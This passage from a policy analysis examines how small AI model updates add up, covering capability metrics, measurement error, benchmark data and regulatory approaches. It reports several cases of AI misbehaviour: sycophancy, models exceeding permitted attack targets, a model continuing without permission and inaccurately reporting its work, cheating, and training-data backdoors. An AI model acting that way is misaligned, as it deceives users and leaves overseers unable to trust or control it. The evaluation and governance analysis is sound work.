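Both distances ignore direction. A model that falls from 3 to 2.6 in reasoning is as far from the original as one that rises to 3.4. This makes sense for Pacchiardi and colleagues, who want to know when a model has become a different one. A safety reviewer is usually more worried about rises and could count only those, though a fall can matter if the model got worse at recognising dangerous requests.

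More seriously, none of the four domains is biology or hacking. An update could teach a model the missing steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure without noticeably changing its general reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a capability profile won't class a model as new if it has improved only at a few specific tasks. The profiles also measure abilities, and a model's tendencies may change while its abilities stay the same, as happened when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave the details to later work.

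They set no limit for either distance because they consider that a policy choice. Data on how many existing models each possible limit would reclassify would also help, but they don't have those data.

### Measuring agreement between answers

Two models can get the same score while answering many questions differently. *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which measures how much two models' answers agree after adjusting for chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider using it to compare a model with its altered version.

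Testers give both models the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability that each assigns to every option. They then calculate how often the models would agree if each picked an option according to its probabilities:

$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\, p_2(o)$$

*D* is the set of questions, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question *x*, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities. Good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the next step is to work out how much agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally good:

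$$c_{exp} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2) \cdot \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

Here $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both make the same mistake. CAPA is the observed agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

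$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models, and −1 means perfect disagreement.

For example, a model might get 80 questions right on a 100-question test with four options per question. For simplicity, this example assumes that each model is certain of its answers. After an update, the model still gets 80 right, but 10 answers that were right are now wrong, 10 that were wrong are now right, and the other 10 wrong answers are unchanged. The two versions agree on 80 questions, while the expected agreement is about 65%, so CAPA is about 0.42. Another update corrects four wrong answers and changes nothing else, which raises the score to 84 and gives a CAPA of about 0.87. The first update changed far more answers than the second, even though it left the score unchanged.

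CAPA is therefore a useful supplement to scores, but it doesn't measure the total change across several updates. If each of five updates changes the answers to 5 questions out of 100, the last model may differ from the first on 25 questions, or on fewer if later updates reverse earlier ones. The developer can't tell which has happened from the separate CAPA values, and has to compare M5 with M0 directly.

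A fixed limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for deciding whether a model is distinct, can also mislead reviewers, because a model that isn't certain of its answers scores below 1 even when compared with itself. If it gives 80% to the correct option on every question and divides the rest evenly among the other three, its CAPA with itself is exactly 0. Real models are more confident about some questions than others, so they would score higher, but a reviewer should still first calculate the original's CAPA with itself and look for a drop from that level. A simpler version of CAPA avoids the problem by counting only the option the model chooses, but Goel and colleagues found it less predictive of how models affect each other when one grades or trains another.

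Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to CAPA. With CAPA, covering everything a general-purpose model can do question by question would take an impractical number of benchmarks. CAPA also depends more on which benchmarks the tester picks, and profiles have proved better at predicting performance on unfamiliar tasks. Testers can also use the profile tests to decide whether something is a general-purpose model.

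These reasons are good if the question is whether M5 is a new model, but weaker for a safety reviewer who already knows which abilities to worry about. That reviewer can run CAPA on virology questions alone and find a narrow change that the broad profile misses. As with profiles, the result won't show whether the change made the model more dangerous, so the reviewer still has to look at the answers.

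### Cheaper substitutes for testing behaviour

Because this testing takes effort, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider whether a developer could predict the change in behaviour from an update's cost, its computation, the amount and variety of its data, the number of weights it altered, or similar facts. They conclude that nobody can set limits on such figures without running experiments first. An efficient fine-tuning method may have the same effect as an inefficient one with a fraction of the computation. Storing a model's weights less precisely uses no training data but can still make the model worse. Adding a skill to a model is also much harder than removing one, so the same amount of training has a different effect depending on whether it adds or removes a skill.

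They suggest a separate set of experiments for each common method. For quantisation, researchers would store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, measure how far each model's profile moved, and check whether the number of bits predicted the size of the move. If it did, regulators could translate a limit on behaviour into a limit on bits per weight.

This could save a lot of testing for a single update. It would be less helpful for a series unless the experiments also covered repeated changes, because a rule based on an ordinary model's first fine-tune may not hold for a model's fifth.

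### Measurement error across a series

Every score so far in the M series has a standard error of 2 points. When a reviewer subtracts one score from another, the errors of both affect the result. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$$

The 4-point gain from M0 to M1 is therefore only 1.4 standard errors. If the update had done nothing, an apparent gain at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The 20-point gain from M0 to M5 is 7.1 standard errors, which would practically never occur by chance.

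At the usual 95% confidence level, a developer would need a difference of about 5.5 points to call a change real. If each update truly adds 4 points, the developer will detect any given update only about 29% of the time. It could easily report "no significant change" several times in a row while following normal scientific practice. It would be a mistake to treat "no significant change" as "no change" and add zero to the running total. The comparison between M0 and M2 already shows a gain of 8 points, or 2.8 standard errors, which would be significant even though neither single step is.

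Adding up the measured steps works only if the developer uses one score for each model. The intermediate scores then cancel out, and the sum is M5's score minus M0's. If the developer instead retests both models for every comparison, it makes ten measurements for the five steps, and the errors from all ten accumulate. The total is then 20 points with a standard error of about 6.3, which is still a clear increase but a much less precise estimate than the direct comparison gives.

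Distances between profiles have a worse problem, because taking absolute values turns random errors into apparent movement. Suppose each of the four capability levels has a standard error of 0.1, and a developer compares two identical models. The L1 distance should be zero, but on average it will be about 0.45. Five such comparisons would add up to about 2.3, even though nothing had changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model with some randomness will differ from itself and that any limit must allow for this. For a series, the allowance has to grow with the number of steps, which is another reason to compare the first model directly with the last.

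Developers can reduce the random error that comes from using a limited number of questions. Four times as many questions would halve it, and a 4-point step would then be 2.8 standard errors. Using the same questions for both models also helps, because an unusually hard question then affects both scores. Neither method corrects for a faulty test. For example, Anthropic's error over Claude Opus 4's cheating rate was far larger than chance could explain.

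### Testing the latest model against the threshold

The developer could skip adding up the updates' effects and check only whether the latest model has reached the capability threshold of 65. It then wouldn't need to know which methods the updates used or how much computation they took.

The statistics are also simpler, because the threshold is a fixed number and the only error is in the model's own score. M3's 62 is 1.5 standard errors below the line and M4's 66 is half a standard error above it, so neither result is conclusive. A cautious reviewer might require 95% confidence that a model is below 65. With a standard error of 2, the score would have to be no higher than about 61.7, so M2 would pass and M3 would narrowly fail. M3 would pass if it still scored 62 on a test with four times as many questions, because the limit would rise to about 63.4. This gives the developer a reason to pay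 for more precise tests.

Existing law leaves room for direct testing. California uses computation to decide which models its law covers, but it also requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds and how they assess them. The European Commission lets a provider use benchmark results to challenge the presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence and can't rely on safeguards to argue that the model is harmless. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones. Because that standard changes as those models improve, the comparison doesn't show whether the model has reached a fixed level of danger.

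Direct testing can underestimate a model's capability if the test is weak. Suppose the testers' prompts bring out 4 points less than a determined attacker could. M3's real level would then be 66, and the developer would release a model over the threshold believing it was under. A comparison with M0 is less vulnerable to this problem, because the same weak prompts would lower both scores by the same amount and leave the 12-point difference unchanged. The comparison would at least show the developer how quickly the series was approaching the threshold.

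A threshold also covers only the danger it was set for. CAPA can help the developer decide what else to test for, though it can't show that a model is dangerous. If M4's answers to computing questions agree much less with M0's than M3's did, the developer knows to look for new hacking skills, even if it has no threshold for them.

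## What observed series of updates show

Every update in the M series raises the score by exactly 4 points. Real models improve less evenly, and an update can change how a model behaves without much change in what it can do. Public data on several commercial models show small gains in capability adding up. There is less evidence on gradual changes in behaviour, and most of it comes from experiments on small models.

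### Capability from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines benchmark results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives this score for six models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and April 2026, along with the changes in score, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Released | Score | Confidence interval | Change from previous release | Change from GPT-5 |
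|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | 147.2–156.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 151.2–160.3 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 | +2.1 | +5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–163.8 | +0.4 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 | +2.4 | +8.6 |

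The score changes between releases range from a slight fall to a gain of 3.9 points, and they total 8.6 points over eight and a half months, or about 12 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score from any developer has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI's scores rose almost as fast through releases that changed only the decimal in the model's name.

If a developer had promised a full assessment after any gain of 5 points, none of these models would have needed one when compared with the previous release, but GPT-5.3 Codex would have when compared with GPT-5.

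The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap a great deal, so the scores are weak evidence that any particular release was better than the one before. The evidence of improvement across the whole series is clearer, although GPT-5's interval ends at 156.34, just below the start of GPT-5.5's at 156.38. A model's score can also change between editions of the index. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points in an earlier table and 153.43 in the table used here. That difference of 0.56 is larger than the difference between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4.

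Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than changes to the weights, since models that reason for longer often score better. Epoch AI lists results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at "high" reasoning effort, but for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 it also lists results at a stronger setting, "xhigh".

It is also unclear whether these six models form one series in the EU's sense, which depends on a shared pre-training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5.5 had its own run. If so, the European Commission would treat it as a new model. It is unknown whether the other five share one earlier run, and GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, may be a side branch. Outsiders can't add up the six models' computation because Epoch AI gives a figure for only one, GPT-5 (6.6×10^25 FLOP), and labels it speculative.

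If The Next Web is right, the largest gain on the index came with GPT-5.2, which did not have a fully retrained base, and the new base added a smaller 2.4 points. A reviewer who waited for a new pre-training run would have started after the index had already risen 6.2 points.

These are points of general ability. They don't show how much better the models became at anything dangerous, which takes a more specific test.

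### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for two checkpoints of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had each checkpoint attempt two simulated attacks on small, undefended computer networks that the attacker had already entered. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" involves an industrial control system.

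The earlier Mythos checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer one completed it in 6 of 10 and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Decoder reports that no model, including the earlier checkpoint, had completed Cooling Tower before.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the rise from three successes to six reflects a real difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of at least three would appear about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The Cooling Tower result isn't conclusive either. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts and failed them all, equally good checkpoints would produce a gap that large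 about 21% of the time.

There is other evidence of an improvement. Epoch AI, which combined cybersecurity results into its own index, distinguishes an "early" version of Mythos Preview from a "much stronger" April version. A safety reviewer also doesn't need to prove that the newer checkpoint is better, because its three successes show that it can complete Cooling Tower, at least under these conditions. The earlier checkpoint may have been able to as well, despite its failures.

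The conditions favoured the attacker. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI concludes that its estimates of frontier capabilities can change with later versions of the same model, without a new release. Anthropic gave the April version to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access for selected organisations. If AISI's newer checkpoint is that version, anyone relying on AISI's first results would have underestimated the model the participants were using, and could not have told from the name "Mythos Preview" that it differed from the one AISI first tested.

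### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of changes interacting to alter a model's behaviour. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much reliance on users' short-term feedback. In a second account a few days later, it attributed the problem to several changes acting together.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them. They included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from users' ratings probably also increased sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory increased it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

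A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main training signal pulls the model away from flattery with a strength of 10, and each of three changes pulls it towards flattery with a strength of 4. When each change is tested alone, the main signal is stronger and the model stays honest. When all three are in place, their combined strength of 12 exceeds 10 and the model begins to flatter.

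The consequences went beyond compliments. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI didn't publish figures for how sycophantic the model would have been with each change alone, so one change may have caused most of the sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it could know only that each change looked beneficial on what it did measure. The case is also poor evidence of gradual drift. Users got a more balanced model as soon as OpenAI restored the previous version, so most of the problem must have arisen in this one update.

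Before the incident, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI used tests of hallucination (made-up facts) and deception more to follow overall progress. It then promised several changes:

- It would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and trials with users looked good.
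- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model by hand.
- It would sometimes offer a new version first to users who volunteered to test it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The last promise corrected a mistake OpenAI made with the April update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced in advance. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". These rules are sensible, and the April update might well have failed under them. But they apply to one launch at a time, and none requires comparing a new version with anything older than the one it replaces, so five updates could still pass even if each made the model slightly more flattering.

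### Experiments on repeated fine-tuning

Researchers have looked for that kind of gradual loss by fine-tuning models that refuse harmful requests and then measuring how often they still refuse. Refusals can weaken even when the training data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports one round of training for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, on school mathematics, classifying opinions as positive or negative, and programming. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often. Adding some harmful examples weakened refusals further.

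Longer training also does more damage to safety. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data and tested it after different numbers of passes through the data. The success rate of attacks rose from 1.5% before training to nearly 100% within 20 passes. The rate rose less with mathematics and programming data, but it kept rising as training continued, even as the models improved at their tasks. Several protective methods slowed the rise but did not stop it. These results come from single long fine-tunes, though, not a series of separate updates.

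Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tested something closer to a real series of updates. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct in three rounds, first on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then programming. Each round used 5,000 examples, and they repeated the sequence five times with different random starting points. Their safety score, out of 100, averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how free it is from social bias.

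| Training | Llama: safety | Llama: skill in the three fields | Llama: general knowledge | Mistral: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 88.7 |
| Three ordinary rounds | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 | 39.2 |
| Three rounds with 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 | 61.2 |
| Three rounds with SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 | 82.6 |

Llama's safety score fell by more than half over three ordinary rounds of training, while its general knowledge barely changed and its skill in the three fields rose by 24.5 points. A developer who looked only at capability tests would have considered the project a success. Mixing safety examples into each round prevented a little under half of the loss.

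SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues' method, did better. It first identifies the directions in which changes to the weights would most affect safety, then largely prevents new training from changing the weights in those directions. After each round, it measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. If that rate has fallen by more than 5% from the original model's, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples. Across the five repetitions, only 3 of the 15 rounds required this extra training.

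The check compares each round's model with the original, so small drops in the refusal rate can't build up unnoticed.

The final scores can't show how much of the loss each round caused. If each round had removed the same share of Llama's safety score, that share would be about 22%, but one round may have caused most of the loss. Separating the effect of repeated updates from that of more training would require comparing three rounds with a single round on the same 15,000 examples.

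Some research examines how the loss happens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how a model's weights drift towards directions associated with unsafe behaviour during fine-tuning, which would fit a gradual decline. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the loss is a structural property of fine-tuning.

That may be true of fine-tuning that leaves safety out, but it doesn't show that commercial models get steadily less safe with each update. Leading developers include safety training in their own updates, and some updates make models safer. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, cooperated with flagrant misuse less often than Opus 4 did. The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, far smaller than leading ones. Most of the researchers were also proposing a remedy, which gives them some reason to choose settings where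 the problem is severe. Their results apply most directly to a downstream company that fine-tunes an open model several times and tests only whether it does the job better.

### Version numbers as a guide

Developers choose their own version numbers, which are poor guides to the size of a change. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each raised the version by 0.1, but one scored slightly lower than its predecessor and the other scored 3.9 points higher. GPT-5.5 was also a step of 0.1, yet OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called it "a new class of intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

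The gains between Anthropic's numbered versions are no more regular. On the same index, Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of Opus 4.5 by 5.9 points, but Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.6 by only 0.8. The total gain from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.8 a year later was 15.2 points, though the major version number stayed at 4.

A new first digit in a model's version number can also bring little overall improvement. OpenAI's current models include the flagship Astra and the cheaper Sol. When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in which it had the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming benchmarks, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 19 percentage points ahead on Terminal-Bench but 4 points behind on DeepSWE.

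GPT-6 Astra's behaviour changed a great deal. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found the newer model more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. An update can therefore look safer on one test of staying within bounds and more dangerous on another.

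The next 0.1 update, GPT-6.1 Astra, improved in one respect and got worse in others. OpenAI shelved it in late September 2026, before its planned October release. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. It had improved on "laziness", giving up when a task becomes difficult. These changes may be connected, since a model that tries harder to finish a task has more chances to overstep its instructions.

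Shortly afterwards OpenAI released a different model with the same number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in several kinds of work at a fifth of the price. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* relays the company's figures comparing the two Sol models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.4 percentage points higher on DeepSWE and more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of scientific work. The failure rate in a safety test of computer use fell from 17.4% to 4.3%, and the rate of attempts to get around warnings fell from 64.4% to 23.5%.

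No one could have predicted from the version number 6.1 alone which of these models OpenAI would hold back. The figures for Sol are OpenAI's own, and there are fewer details about Astra. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't identify them.

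Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, was enough to reveal the problem because GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard. It might not have been enough if GPT-6 Astra's behavior had already worsened. Without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was still better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had considered fit to release.

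## The arguments for reviewing the series, each release or the developer

OpenAI could stop GPT-6.1 Astra by judging that release alone, but people who favor reviewing the whole series worry about models that get only slightly more dangerous with each update. Others defend separate decisions because they are quicker and make it clear who is responsible. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes regulating the company and attaching no legal importance to where one model ends and the next begins.

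Existing rules don't settle whether to review the series, each release or the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that frameworks for advanced AI largely use the same tools, such as risk assessment and public disclosure, but differ on what to govern.

### The case for reviewing the series

The argument has three premises:

1. The harm a model can do depends on what it can do now, however it got there.
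2. Updates that each fall below every trigger can add up to a dangerous change.
3. A reviewer who examines one update may not see the others.

Its supporters conclude that somebody must judge the total change since the last full assessment.

Harm almost certainly depends on the current model. A person who wants help with a weapon gets the same help from M4 whether its developer reached a score of 66 in one update or four. But this also supports the main objection to series review, which is that if only the current model matters, the developer can test every release against a fixed capability threshold and ignore the model's history. For example, M4's score of 66 is over the threshold of 65 regardless of what M3 scored.

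Industry has argued for something similar. Microsoft's *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* describes capability tests, rather than training compute, as the best measure of a model. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent this paper to Germany's economics ministry in June 2025, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The software trade association BSA (2025) also wants the law to take account of a model's core capabilities, and calls the EU's compute threshold arbitrary.

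The objection would succeed if developers could run thorough tests on every release, but the most demanding tests cost too much for that, so developers rely on lighter checks. Suppose M4's true score is 66 and the test has its usual standard error of 2 points. Chance alone would then produce a result below 65 about 31% of the time. If the testers' prompts also bring out 4 points less than a skilled attacker could, M4 would pass about 93% of the time. A reviewer who sees only M4 would miss one reason to distrust a score of 63, which is that each earlier update added about 4 points.

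Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a law applies only to models that have shown dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive not to look for them. Requiring the same tests for every release, whatever the results, removes most of this incentive, although a developer might still prefer an easy test.

A model's history can also reveal faults that tests of the finished model miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone plants malicious text in the training data so that the model malfunctions when its input contains a particular cue. If an attacker did this to M2, M3, M4 and M5 might inherit the fault. Testers who didn't know the cue could examine M5 without finding the fault, but an investigator who discovered the tampering in M2's data would know which later models to suspect.

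There is good evidence that small updates can add up. OpenAI's models gained 8.6 points on Epoch AI's index from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, although no single release gained more than 3.9. Critics mainly object to how regulators add updates together. The Commission's draft rule for downstream companies added the computation used for their changes to that of the original training. Microsoft warned that this would make companies avoid minor safety changes to stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For instance, a model trained with 9.9×10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold after a safety fine-tune of 2×10^23 FLOP, about 2% more computation.

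That is a sound objection to a sharp limit on cumulative compute, a test the Commission dropped for downstream companies. It applies much less to a running total of capability gains, because a fine-tune that only makes M2 better at refusing dangerous requests adds nothing to the total.

Counting too little computation causes a different problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that if developers could leave out repeated computation and discarded branches of development, they could game the rules and keep much of their work from oversight. Microsoft wanted the Commission to stop counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, because developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't separate out the computation for the part they use. Both concerns are reasonable, and they are another reason to add up test scores where possible.

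Whether a reviewer can see the other updates depends mostly on records. The European Commission's draft would have required providers to update their technical documentation whenever they made a different version available. Microsoft asked for small updates to be exempt, saying that revising the documents for every minor fine-tune "could discourage safety improvements" and might disclose sensitive data. It also complained that outside companies making equally small changes did not have to do the same.

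Microsoft gave no figures for this burden. A developer could log the date, training method and test scores of each update, which would take far less work than the update itself. It could show the log to reviewers without publishing it. The reviewer of M4 could then see M0's score too and add up the changes without repeating any earlier assessment.

### The case for separate decisions

People who favour separate decisions point out that evidence about an update exists only once the developer has built it. A regulator that approved or rejected M0 to M5 as one project in month 0 would have to guess how the later models would turn out.

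A new model's abilities used to be easier to predict. Caputo (2025) explains that scaling laws, which relate abilities to the resources used in pre-training, let regulators make rough predictions, but also reports increasing evidence that development by scaling up pre-training is ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Many people had expected a much larger model than GPT-4, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and it did significantly better in mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models in those fields. It almost certainly used less computation than the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

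It is hard to predict how a series of models will develop, which is a good reason not to approve the whole series in advance. A reviewer can still assess the series later by comparing M4 with M0 once M4 exists.

Separate decisions also make responsibility clearer. If M4 causes harm, a regulator can ask who approved its release and what they knew. If reviewers assess a ten-month project as a whole, each team can truthfully say that its own update was small.

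Industry groups make a related argument that companies that modify another developer's model should answer only for their own changes. BSA thinks a company that adapts a model to filter emails, for example, shouldn't have the same duties as the developer of a model with broad public uses. AFME, which represents financial firms in Europe, asked the Commission to confirm that fine-tuning is a normal activity for companies that use these models. eco, an association of internet companies, complained that neither the AI Act nor the draft Code of Practice specified how much fine-tuning counts as a modification.

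These are fair requests from companies that make narrow changes, but they are less convincing as a defence of the M series. Whoever approves M4 is offering the public a model that scores 66, including everything it gained from earlier updates. A named person should therefore sign off each release, but should consider more than the 4 points gained in the latest update.

Deciding on each release separately also requires a known standard. The advocacy group ARI claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of advanced models based on unspecified criteria. If so, developers can't know whether officials compare a model with the previous release, an older one or a fixed limit.

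Delay is the hardest objection for supporters of series review to answer, because it can make people less safe. If a full assessment took six weeks, assessing all five updates would take 30 weeks, about 70% of the ten months in which the developer releases them. If the developer found a serious fault in M2 and trained a fix in two weeks, users would wait eight weeks for it.

A simple calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let *h* be the harm that the known fault causes each week and *d* the length of the assessment in weeks. Let *p* be the chance that the fix has introduced a new fault that the assessment would catch, and *H* the harm that the new fault would cause. It is better to assess the fix before release only if

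$$pH > dh$$

If the known fault causes 10 harmful incidents a week, delaying the fix for a six-week assessment allows 60 more incidents. If the fix has a 1% chance of introducing a new fault that would cause 1,000 incidents, the expected harm is 10 incidents, so the developer should release it immediately. If the new fault would cause 10,000 incidents, the expected harm is 100 and the developer should wait. For a model close to a biological weapons threshold, the harm from a new fault could be large enough to justify a long delay even when its probability is tiny.

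A developer can avoid this choice by restoring an earlier model that has already passed review, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only if the earlier model doesn't have the same fault. Otherwise the developer can release the fix after a lighter check and complete the full assessment later.

The draft Code of Practice let providers skip some requirements for a modified model if its score on every relevant benchmark was no higher than the original's. To save more work, Microsoft suggested requiring this only in most of six categories of test: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial awareness, long documents, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering.

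A majority means four of the six, so scores in the other two could rise without limit. If those two were autonomy and software engineering, the model might become much better at hacking and still pass. Comparing each update with the original model wouldn't prevent this, because the same two scores could keep rising with every update. The draft's other conditions, which excluded modifications likely to increase general capabilities or create new risks, might still rule out such a model, but the benchmark condition would no longer help much in enforcing them.

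### The case for reviewing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that both approaches depend too heavily on the idea of a separate model. They argue that:

- Legislators can't define a "new model" well enough to make important duties depend on it.
- Many risks come from a company's activities as a whole, not from the properties of one model.
- The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so a legal test based on companies will need fewer revisions.

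They conclude that the law should cover the large developers of advanced AI and address their procedures as well as their products. Their sample law applies to any company or person that spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

As with the M series, it is difficult to define what counts as a new model. If every small change to the weights or the surrounding software creates a new model, developers must publish many disclosures of little value. If the definition covers only larger changes, legislators have to decide in advance which technical features matter, and they may choose badly. Models that keep learning while people use them would make this harder, because they might have no distinct releases to review.

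Their examples of risks that don't belong to any one model are more persuasive. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method, which a foreign government could then steal. It might quietly abolish an internal safeguard, or employ somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Comparing M4 with M0 wouldn't reveal any of these.

Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous model that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own review, but together they might do serious damage. A misaligned model could help train its successors or monitor the company's security, and so spread its faults beyond its own series.

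Some supporters of reviewing the developer compare AI companies with banks. A pharmaceutical company can't usually make a drug riskier after shipping it, so regulators can examine the drug itself, but a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight through a failure in its processes. The comparison works well for a model that people use through its developer's servers, since the developer can change it every day. It works less well for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't change the copies other people hold, so a thorough examination before release matters much more.

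One objection is that a law based on spending misses smaller companies. If M0's weights were public, a firm with a few million dollars could make all five updates itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer for those models. They maintain that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks. That is probably true, but it means developer review would supplement other rules rather than replace them.

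Another objection is that a review of a company's procedures may confirm only that they exist. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that no existing law requires developers' safety practices to deal adequately with the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The legal claim is too broad if it includes the EU, where the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, but it fits American laws that rely mainly on disclosure.

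Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify how strict the rules should be. Their options range from disclosure alone to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before especially risky decisions. A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules legally bind all frontier developers, supervised by a government agency. Critics of this model expect that the industry will capture the organisation or that its rules will stifle companies. To address these concerns, the proposal calls for careful governance design and would let developers appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

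### California's summaries of internal risk

California has adopted part of the developer-based approach. According to Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

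The legal duty is separate from the public report that a developer publishes with a new or substantially modified model, so it also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Suppose the developer finished M5 but kept it in-house for six months to write software and help train the next model. Without a release, it would publish no report, but it would still have to summarise any assessment of the risks from this internal use.

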